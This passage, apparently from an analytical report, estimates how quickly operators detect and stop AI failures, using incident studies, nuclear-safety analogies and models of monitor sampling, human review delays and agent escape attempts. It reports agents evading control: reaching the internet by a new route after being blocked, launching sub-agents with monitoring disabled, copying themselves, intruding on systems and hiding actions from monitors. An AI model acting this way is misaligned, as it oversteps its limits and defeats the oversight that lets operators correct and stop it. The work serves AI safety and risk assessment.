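Ranganathan and colleagues examined all 156 incidents that Microsoft rated 2 or 2.5 for severity between April and June 2025 on one platform that runs AI models for customers. The severity scale runs from 0 (most critical) to 4 (least critical). Five engineers sorted the incidents by cause. When engineers relabelled 31 of them as a check, about 90% of the labels matched the originals.

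| Cause | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The software that runs the model | 94 | Timeouts, too little memory, crashes |
| Infrastructure | 31 | Faulty machines, bad deployment templates |
| Model configuration | 25 | Missing or incorrect request headers |
| Operations | 6 | Misconfigured alerts, problems during a release |

Monitoring detected 115 of the 156 incidents (74%) before customers reported them. That is higher than the 61.7% in Chen and colleagues' sample, but the later study covers only serious incidents on one platform, so the difference is not evidence that Microsoft's monitoring had improved. In almost half of the cases (75), engineers only watched the system. They changed code or settings in 44 cases and added capacity in 15.

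This study gives durations in hours, measured from onset to mitigation. A quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours in April and about 49 hours in May. Knight, CrowdStrike, Tay and Grok all ended sooner than that, so a well-known failure is not necessarily a long one. The comparison is loose, because an incident on this platform usually affected a single endpoint (one address to which customers send requests), and engineers had less reason to hurry than Knight's staff did.

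### What the studies leave out

Neither study covers the failures that matter most to people who worry about AI behaving badly. Ranganathan and colleagues list an HTTP error code, which a server sends when it fails to fulfil a request, for each of their 156 incidents. Their sample would therefore not include a model that works normally but gives harmful advice. GPT-4o's flattering answers were delivered without an error code, and so were most of Grok's abusive ones, as far as anyone outside xAI can tell.

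In 14.5% of the serious incidents Chen and colleagues studied, the model returned an invalid answer. Most of these (10.7% of all serious incidents) involved poor or irrelevant content, and the rest (3.8%) involved filters that let harmful content through or blocked harmless requests. Users often had to report these incidents themselves. The study does not give a separate mitigation time for them, so it cannot show whether a bad answer takes longer to deal with than a crash. Neither study includes agents that break out of a test.

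The samples also omit some of the longest and worst incidents. Chen and colleagues excluded any that were still active. Ranganathan and colleagues have no incidents rated 0 or 1, the most critical levels, either because none occurred or because their selection left them out. They also reported the median and the 75th percentile because these are more useful in an engineering team's daily work than extreme cases, but the unpublished upper quarter is the most important part for estimating how badly a response could go.

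### Why averages mislead

The mean exposure time for the seven failures in the table is about 14.7 days, mostly because of two long failures. The other five lasted five days or less, and the median is at most 16 hours. The start date of the OpenAI agents' failure is disputed, and counting from 8 July instead of 26 May lowers the mean to about 8.6 days but leaves the median unchanged.

Incident durations are also skewed in larger collections. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) gathers public reports of software failures, and Nash (2022), in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, counted 1,856 reports from 610 organisations. According to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, 53% of the incidents in the database's 2021 report ended within two hours, while a small number lasted far longer.

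A common model for such durations is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. If $m$ is the median and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the logarithm, then

$$\text{mean} = m\,e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

*Measuring Incident Duration* fits this model to one company's figures from Davidovič's report for Google. Half of the company's incidents lasted less than 67 minutes, and 5% lasted more than 528 minutes. The fitted curve has a median of about 70 minutes and $\sigma = 1.25$, which gives a mean of about 153 minutes. Under this model, 73% of incidents are shorter than the mean, and the longest 10% account for almost half of the total incident time.

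The problem is worse if durations follow a power law, in which very long incidents are even more common. Under some power laws the mean is infinite, so the sample average never stabilizes as more incidents are added. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) argues that incidents follow a power law, and that changes in a company's mean time to resolve therefore carry no useful information. The post suggests that engineers ask whether most of their downtime over the past year came from many short incidents or a few long ones.

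Davidovič tested how well mean incident duration reveals a real improvement. He simulated pairs of samples based on three companies' incident records, shortened every incident in one sample by 10%, and compared the two means. Blameless' *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?* quotes the results. The shortened sample had the longer mean in 38% of the simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third. The third company's rate was lowest because it had by far the most incidents. Nash, in *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, describes a similar experiment with the VOID's data, in which even a company with thousands of incidents sometimes got a misleading result.

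*Measuring Incident Duration* also treats the mean as misleading but argues against abandoning durations altogether. It compares the averages of their logarithms, which extreme values distort much less. This method detected a 10% improvement only about 8% of the time with 100 incidents before a change and 100 after it, but 96% of the time with 4,000 in each group. An organisation with 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect those 8,000 incidents, while 80 such organisations could do it in one year. Large improvements are much easier to detect. With 100 incidents in each group, the method detected a halving of durations in about 97% of simulations.

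This objection is persuasive for routine incidents, of which there are thousands, but it helps little with failures like the seven in the table. De Vesine and Luck, who work at the monitoring company Datadog, warn that mean time to recovery is misleading when events are rare, and serious AI failures with published times are rarer than the incidents they had in mind.

Chen and colleagues' sample is so large that chance is unlikely to explain the difference between their averages of 1.12 and 0.65. But the averages don't show that a typical generative-AI incident took 1.7 times as long as a typical incident elsewhere. Skewed durations could produce the same averages if most incidents took equally long and a few AI incidents lasted for weeks.

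Duration is also a poor measure of harm or competence. Verica, the company that started the VOID, reported in 2022 that an incident's duration and severity were unrelated. CrowdStrike's 78-minute incident did far more damage than ChatGPT's overuse of goblins, which lasted months. Surfing Complexity's *TTR* (2024) cites John Allspaw's point that a long duration could mean either a hard problem handled well or an easy one handled badly.

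### Failures that never become public

The seven failures are well known because they went badly. Suppose operators stop 900 failures within an hour and take five days to stop another 100. If one in 50 of the quick stops and half of the slow ones become public, readers will hear about 18 quick stops and 50 slow ones. Slow stops will make up 74% of the published cases, although they were only 10% of all failures.

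Some bias of this kind seems to affect the table, since more than half of the incidents in the VOID ended within two hours, compared with two of the seven in the table. The VOID includes only incidents that organisations chose to publish or others wrote about, so the true share of short incidents may be even higher.

Near misses, in which staff fix a problem before customers notice, are especially rare in the database. InfoQ gives three likely reasons: they are harder to detect, they often don't trigger a company's formal incident process, and publishing them can make the company look bad. Nash describes an exception from GitLab in 2019. An engineer noticed that a database server in a test environment could not reconnect after a restart. The team then found that an expired certificate would make the live service reject any interrupted connection, and planned a repair before that happened.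 Because there was no outage, a collection of outage durations would normally omit this case.

The Microsoft studies avoid most of this bias because they draw on internal records, including incidents that were never publicized. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, 19.7% ended without any human fix, a share that can't be estimated from famous cases.

Laws that require developers to report incidents could also reduce the bias, but those in force in 2026 do not require all the dates needed to measure how long detection and stopping took. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act gives large developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state. The report must include the date of the incident, the reason it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved a model in internal use. It does not have to include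 the date the developer discovered the incident or the date it was stopped. The law also covers only the most serious incidents, so Claude's degraded answers in 2025 would not have qualified.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but does not specify which times to include. The accompanying voluntary code of practice calls for the incident's start and end dates, or the best available estimates. Regulators could use those to calculate an exposure time in days, but could not divide it into detection and response, because the code does not call for the date when staff recognized the problem. The public may see even less, since California keeps individual reports confidential and plans to publish only anonymised summaries.

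### The chance that the next failure sets a record

One useful result doesn't require an average or any assumption about how durations are distributed. Let $T_1, \dots, T_n$ be the exposure times of past failures and $T_{n+1}$ that of the next one. These times are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint probability. Loosely, this means knowing which failure came last doesn't help predict how long it lasted.

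If there are no ties, exactly one of the $n+1$ failures is the longest. Exchangeability makes each of them equally likely to be that one, so

$$P\big(T_{n+1} > \max(T_1, \dots, T_n)\big) = \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Given the seven failures in the table, the next comparable one has a one-in-eight chance of lasting longer than 55 days. By the same reasoning, after $n$ failures, the chance that at least one of the next $k$ will set a new record is $k/(n+k)$, which is one-half for the next seven. The formula doesn't measure how far the record might be exceeded or how likely a response is to come too late.

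The dates of the seven cases give some reason to doubt that the cases are exchangeable. The failures of Tay, GPT-4o, Claude and OpenAI's agents each set a record by lasting longer than all earlier ones. Seven different durations can occur in 5,040 orders, and only 197 of those (3.9%) contain at least four records after the first case. That suggests an upward trend, but the evidence is fragile. If the agents' failure lasted 12 days, there were only three records after the first case, and 18.5% of the possible orders contain at least that many.

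Even a real trend would not mean that operators had become slower. The earliest case involved trading software whose effects were obvious within minutes, while most of the recent ones involved AI models whose faults were harder to recognize. A failure that crashes computers would likely end much sooner than one that makes a model's answers slightly worse, so an estimate of one in eight would be too high for a crash and probably too low for a slight decline in answers.

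Operators also change their systems after a failure. If OpenAI meets its new target of alerting staff within 30 minutes, and staff pause agents as they are now supposed to, another failure like the one in 2026 should be much shorter. But the agents will have changed by then, and more capable ones may be better at avoiding detection.

Surfing Complexity objects more broadly that a system in the middle of an incident is not under statistical control, meaning it no longer varies within stable limits. A diagnosis may take minutes or hours depending on whether a particular colleague is on holiday. Such luck makes durations vary widely, but it does not make them non-exchangeable if it is equally likely to affect any incident. Durations become non-exchangeable when there are lasting changes in the technology or in the people responding to incidents.

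The record also depends on which failures the list includes. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins lasted about four months, so including it would more than double the record. Anthropic took at least six months to notice one of Claude's intrusions, although the intrusion had ended long before. The list also omits any ongoing failure that nobody has noticed, and the longer such a failure goes unnoticed, the more likely it is to break the record when somebody finds it.

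## Using measured intervals to set a response window

To judge whether people will stop a failure in time, a modeller has to compare the speed of their response with the speed of the damage. The one-in-eight chance that the next failure will last longer than any of the previous seven does not include this comparison. Nuclear regulators already make it, because a release of radiation harms far fewer people if those nearby have left.

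### What counts as early in a nuclear accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays particular attention to "large early releases" of radioactive material. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, traces the term to a 1995 guide from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body, which used fixed times. One of the guide's two cases required the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) to fail no later than four hours after the damaged core broke through the reactor vessel, and badly enough to lose its contents within an hour.

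In 1997 the NRC's staff replaced the fixed times with a definition based on evacuation. They counted a significant release as early if it came "before effective evacuation of the close-in population" and could therefore cause prompt health effects.

Suppose everyone can leave the farmland around one plant within two hours of the vessel breaking, but the town around another plant needs ten. If the containment fails after six hours at both plants, neither release is early under the four-hour limit, but the release near the town is early under the staff's definition. Better roads and sirens could make that release late without any change to the reactor.

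This definition affects which changes plant owners may make, because an owner who wants to change how a plant runs estimates the effect on the yearly frequency of large early releases, and the NRC considers that estimate when it decides. In 1997 the staff proposed a guideline of one such release per 100,000 years of a reactor's operation. Owners of plants above it would be expected to propose only changes that lowered the frequency or left it unchanged.

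In answers to common questions about risk assessment, the NRC compared the timing of three well-known accidents:

| Accident | Hours until release | Hours until evacuation began | Large and early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 3 | 54 | No |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 0 | 10.5 | Yes |
| Fukushima Unit 1, 2011 | 15 | 6 | No |

Three Mile Island released very little radioactive material, although it did so long before anyone evacuated. The release at Fukushima was large, but evacuation had begun nine hours earlier. The start of an evacuation is only a rough proxy for the completion of an effective one, which comes later. Nobody outside the Chernobyl plant died of acute radiation effects, so that release is classed as early because of the harm it could have caused.

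"Large" was harder to define than "early". In 1986 the NRC set a guideline for the frequency of large releases without defining the term, and in 1993 its staff gave up trying to write a practical definition. Finland and Canada define a large release by a fixed amount of radioactive caesium.

For an AI system, the equivalent rule is that damage is early if it happens before people can recognize the failure and stop the system. In terms of the measured intervals, this means the exposure time is longer than the time from onset to severe damage. The same failure could therefore do early damage at a company that monitors its models only during office hours, but not at one that also has a night shift.

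Someone still has to decide what counts as severe. Knight's unwanted positions passed the account's limit within about a minute of the market opening, but they took longer to threaten the whole firm. People may also have been able to act faster than the measured exposure times suggest. X left Grok's image editing open for days after it knew how users were abusing the feature.

### The chance of stopping too late

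Nobody knows in advance how long the next failure will last or how quickly it will do damage, so a model should use a range for each. Let $T_R$ be the exposure time, from onset to stop, and $T_D$ the time from onset to severe damage. (Earlier sections used $R$ for response time and $D$ for detection time.) People stop the system too late if $T_R > T_D$.

Suppose both times are lognormal, with medians $m_R$ and $m_D$, and that $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_D$ are the standard deviations of their logarithms. If the times are also independent, the difference $\ln T_R - \ln T_D$ follows a bell curve with mean $\ln m_R - \ln m_D$ and variance $\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_D^2$. The chance that the difference is above zero is

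$$P(T_R > T_D) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln m_R - \ln m_D}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_D^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$.

For an illustration, take a median exposure time of 16 hours, the upper limit for the median of the seven failures, with $\sigma_R = 1.5$ and $\sigma_D = 1$. If severe damage typically takes 72 hours, the chance of stopping too late is

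$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 16 - \ln 72}{\sqrt{1.5^2 + 1^2}}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.83) \approx 20\%.$$

If severe damage typically takes 4 hours, the chance is $\Phi(0.77)$, or about 78%.

With a spread of 1.5, about one failure in six lasts longer than 72 hours, even though the median is 16 hours. Damage also sometimes comes sooner than usual, so comparing the medians alone would make the 72-hour case look safer than it is.

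Both spreads are assumptions. The routine incidents of one company, mentioned in the previous section, had a spread of 1.25. The seven failures have a spread of about 3, partly because they mix trading software with chatbots and agents. The choice changes the results considerably:

| Spread of exposure times ($\sigma_R$) | Too late if damage typically takes 72 hours | Too late if damage typically takes 4 hours |
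|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 17% | 81% |
| 1.5 | 20% | 78% |
| 3 | 32% | 67% |

A wider spread moves both answers towards 50%, because the medians then matter less. No collection of cases gives a value for $\sigma_D$, because most of the seven failures ended without damage on the scale that risk modellers usually consider.

An operator can also use the formula in reverse, to find how fast its response needs to be. With spreads of 1.5 and 1, keeping the chance of being late to 5% requires

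$$m_R = m_D\, e^{-1.645\sqrt{3.25}} \approx \frac{m_D}{19}.$$

The median exposure time would have to be about 3.7 hours if damage typically takes 72 hours, and about 12 minutes if it typically takes 4 hours. An operator that plans for its typical response to finish just before damage typically occurs would be late about half the time. If the chance of being late is 20% for each failure, the chance of being late at least once in five independent failures is 67%.

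Exposure and time to damage may not be independent. A failure that does damage quickly is often easy to see, as Knight's was, so short exposures may go with short times to damage. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of the two times would lower the 20% to 13% and raise the 78% to 85%. An agent that stole data quickly and quietly would push the correlation in the negative direction, and a correlation of −0.5 would raise the 20% to about 25%.

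### How often a monitor has to look

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, compares similar times for a monitoring program. In their example, an AI trading agent goes wrong and drifts towards its borrowing limit, which it will reach in 20 seconds. A monitor takes readings at regular intervals, but each one is noisy, so it needs many readings before it can raise a reliable alarm.

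If $\Delta$ is the time between readings, $\alpha$ the tolerated level of false alarms and $I$ the information in each reading, the expected delay before detection is

$$\Delta\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{I}\right).$$

The formula includes the half because a fault starts, on average, midway between two readings. Nagaraj and Lee assume $\alpha = 0.001$ and $I = 0.2$, which makes the detection delay about 35 intervals. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, detection takes 3.5 seconds. Stopping the system takes another 0.05 seconds, for a total of 3.55 seconds, well within the 20 available. With a reading every 30 seconds, detection would take more than 17 minutes.

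On these figures, the monitor has to take a reading at least every 0.57 seconds. A monitor that took one every five seconds would get four readings before the agent reached the limit, but would need almost three minutes to detect the problem. Allowing a tenth as many false alarms would raise the detection delay from 35 intervals to 47. The parameters are illustrative, but the example shows why the interval between checks has to be much shorter than the response window.

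Some actions leave no response window. A sent payment or an executed trade, for example, may be impossible to reverse. If an agent takes irreversible actions at an average rate of $\lambda$, the probability of at least one in a period $T$ is $1 - e^{-\lambda T}$. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that no amount of monitoring can lower this probability.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that nothing an operator does while the agent is running changes $\lambda$. The assumption is reasonable when the irreversible act is the first sign of trouble, but agents often do something suspicious beforehand. OpenAI's agents, for instance, had reached the internet three days before they took anything from Hugging Face.

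Nagaraj and Lee propose creating a window where there was none, for example by requiring a second confirmation or holding a payment before it becomes final. Reactor designers do something similar. In 1993 the NRC approved a goal for certain new designs that, in the more likely severe accidents, the containment should stay leak-tight for about 24 hours after core damage begins.

Slowing the damage can be as useful as speeding up the response, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two medians. Extending the median time to damage from 4 hours to 72 reduces the chance of being late from 78% to 20%. To get the same reduction by responding faster, the operator would have to cut its median exposure time from 16 hours to 53 minutes.

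### Counting attempts instead of hours

An agent's chance of escaping its limits may depend more on how many times it tries than on how long it runs. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, models each attempt as a race between several outcomes. The agent may complete its task (with probability $s$), give up safely ($g$) or escape its limits ($e$), or a monitor may stop it ($d$). If none of these happens, it tries again. When the probabilities stay constant and $h = s + g + e + d$, the chance of an escape within $K$ attempts is

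$$F(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1-h)^K\right].$$

Suppose the task is impossible, so $s = 0$. On each attempt, the agent has a 1% chance of escaping and a 1% chance of giving up, and the monitor has a 2% chance of stopping it. The chance of an escape is about 8% within ten attempts and 25% if attempts are unlimited. With unlimited attempts, the chance rises to 33% if the agent hides its actions well enough to halve the monitor's chance of stopping it, and to 50% if there is no working monitor.

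The model counts an agent giving up as a separate safeguard, which exposure times cannot measure. However, in 13 of the 22 incidents Bouke examined, an agent continued when it could have stopped or asked for help. At least six incidents involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits.

To convert a number of attempts into hours, an operator needs to know how fast the agent works. An agent that makes an attempt every ten minutes takes almost 17 hours to make 100. One that makes an attempt every ten seconds takes almost 17 minutes, so an operator's usual response could be fast enough for the slower agent but too late for the faster one.

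Published tests do not yet provide enough data to estimate the model's probabilities. Bouke examined 102 evaluations of agents and found none that reported all the model's inputs. The evaluations used 17 different units to count attempts, and 79 evaluations did not distinguish an agent that ran out of attempts from one that failed.

Incident reports supply some dates. An OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August. That delay doesn't measure how long the portal was exposed, because the agent may have finished long before anyone noticed, as Claude had in the intrusions that Anthropic found months later.

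### How long an alert waits for a person

AI companies could measure much of what these models lack. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that they report their "time-to-review-and-patch". The researchers work at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies AI risks. Their measure adds three delays:

- from an agent's action to an automated monitor's flag
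- from the flag to a person's review
- from the review to a fix

The total is close to the exposure time used here if the action begins the harm and the fix ends it. But a review can start before the reviewers recognize the failure. For example, OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert of 27 June and advised letting the test continue.

Pistillo and colleagues give an example from another OpenAI incident. The monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. Almost nine-tenths of the total time of about 2 hours and 48 minutes passed after the review began, so a faster monitor could have saved at most 15 minutes.

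If that total were OpenAI's median, the formula, with the same spreads as before, would give about a 4% chance of being late for damage that typically takes 72 hours and a 42% chance for damage that typically takes 4 hours. But one incident that the company chose to describe can't establish a median. A full set of such times would be far more useful, particularly if it included the minor cases that never become public.

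Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review only about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so the rest don't go entirely unexamined. Since the monitors flag only one or two transcripts in every thousand, people read roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. At OpenAI, between 0.001% and 0.01% of the records of internal coding agents reach a person.

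Anthropic says it almost always reviews the agent's activity within a week, and within a few days early in a model's deployment. That is fast enough to learn from a failure but too slow to stop one that does its damage in hours. Both companies also have faster procedures for urgent alerts.

A serious incident could make the wait much longer by producing thousands of flags at once. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, a company that reviews 50 flags a week faces 5,000, which would take 100 weeks to clear. A company would put more people on the work in an emergency, and many of the flags might concern the same few agents. Even so, review times measured in a quiet week may not hold during a serious incident, when they matter most. Pistillo and colleagues therefore suggest that governments treat a sudden rise in the measure as a sign that they may need to step in.

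The measure also leaves out failures the monitors miss, because a failure that is never flagged has no review time. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to plant faults among their agents' work and count how many get past both monitors and people. American airport security uses a similar test, projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. AI companies have run tests of this kind on their monitors, but none has published one for the people who review what the monitors flag.

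Adding more monitors will not necessarily catch more faults. Five programs that read the same log, for example, will all miss an action that the log does not record. Nagaraj and Lee show that adding monitors does not remove any error they share. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of monitors only halves the variance of a single one.

### Whether past failures are a fair guide

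The NRC has tried using past accidents to estimate future risk. It counted one large early release, Chernobyl, in about 15,200 reactor-years of operation worldwide, and estimated a rate of about seven per 100,000 reactor-years. This estimate treats all reactors as interchangeable, which the NRC wrote was clearly not valid for Chernobyl and American plants. The median estimate from plant owners' risk models was more than 20 times lower. Those models could underestimate the risk, but much of the difference comes from the choice of which reactors to count. Similar doubts apply to using Knight, Tay or GPT-4o as a baseline for more capable AI.

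Most of the systems in the seven cases did not hide their actions or resist being stopped. Knight's router sent its orders to a public exchange, and Grok posted its abuse where anyone could read it. OpenAI's test agents came closest to evading control when they found a new way to reach the internet after OpenAI closed the old one. Even they seem to have been pursuing their tasks rather than trying to keep themselves running.

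Bouke's wider collection is also mostly about persistence. Google's Gemini broke off each of its three intrusions after detecting that it was attacking a real system. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, failed because of a misconfigured command, and tried seven more times. The collection does include an experiment by the research group Palisade on resistance to shutdown, but the experiment's effects stayed inside a sandbox.

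Future agents may do more to avoid being detected and stopped. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have already launched other agents with monitoring disabled, and that models are getting better at hiding misaligned aims. Concealment would make failures take longer to detect, and an agent that had copied itself elsewhere could also take longer to stop. OpenAI took nine days to find the last copy of its research model, even though nothing suggests that the copy was hidden.

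Agents may also do damage faster than earlier software did, though not in every case. Knight's router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes in 2012, but it could only repeat one mistake, whereas an agent can find a new method when the old one stops working. If faster agents cut the typical time to severe damage from 72 hours to 7.2, and people still took a median of 16 hours to respond, the chance of responding too late would rise from 20% to 67%. If operators also became ten times faster, it would stay at 20%. Software can speed up monitoring, but a small team of reviewers can't easily read ten times as much.

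Having more agents also makes an escape more likely. If each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of escaping and they act independently, the chance that at least one escapes is 63%. That chance may be higher or lower if the agents share what they learn, as OpenAI's did on their message board.

However, operators learn from their failures. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an agent if they can't dismiss a severe alert within 30 minutes, and some monitors block dangerous actions automatically. Where the stop is automatic, how often it fails matters much more than past human delays.

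The old cases arguably still give a lower bound on response time. If people needed 16 hours to stop a chatbot that was publicly praising Hitler, they would presumably need at least as long to stop an agent that was hiding. A model that used the old times would then understate the danger, so if it showed an unacceptable risk, the real risk would be worse.

This argument requires the new failure to be at least as likely as the old ones to last longer than any given length of time. That is plausible when the operator, its tools and the kind of failure stay the same and only concealment is new. The argument also requires damage to come at least as fast as the model assumes.

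The condition can fail because of selection bias, since published failures probably took longer than most to detect and stop. It can also fail when the stakes are higher. OpenAI could roll back GPT-4o slowly and carefully, but it would presumably immediately cut off a model that was attacking a power grid.

Automation can make estimates based on old cases too pessimistic for some kinds of damage and too optimistic for others. Suppose automatic stops end four-fifths of failures within a minute, while agents hide the remaining fifth for a month. If severe damage typically takes 4 hours, the chance of stopping a failure too late is about 20%, compared with the 78% calculated from the old cases' 16-hour median. If severe damage typically takes two weeks, the chance is about 16%, compared with about 5% calculated from the old median. Calculating from the new median, which is under a minute, would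 give almost no risk in either case.
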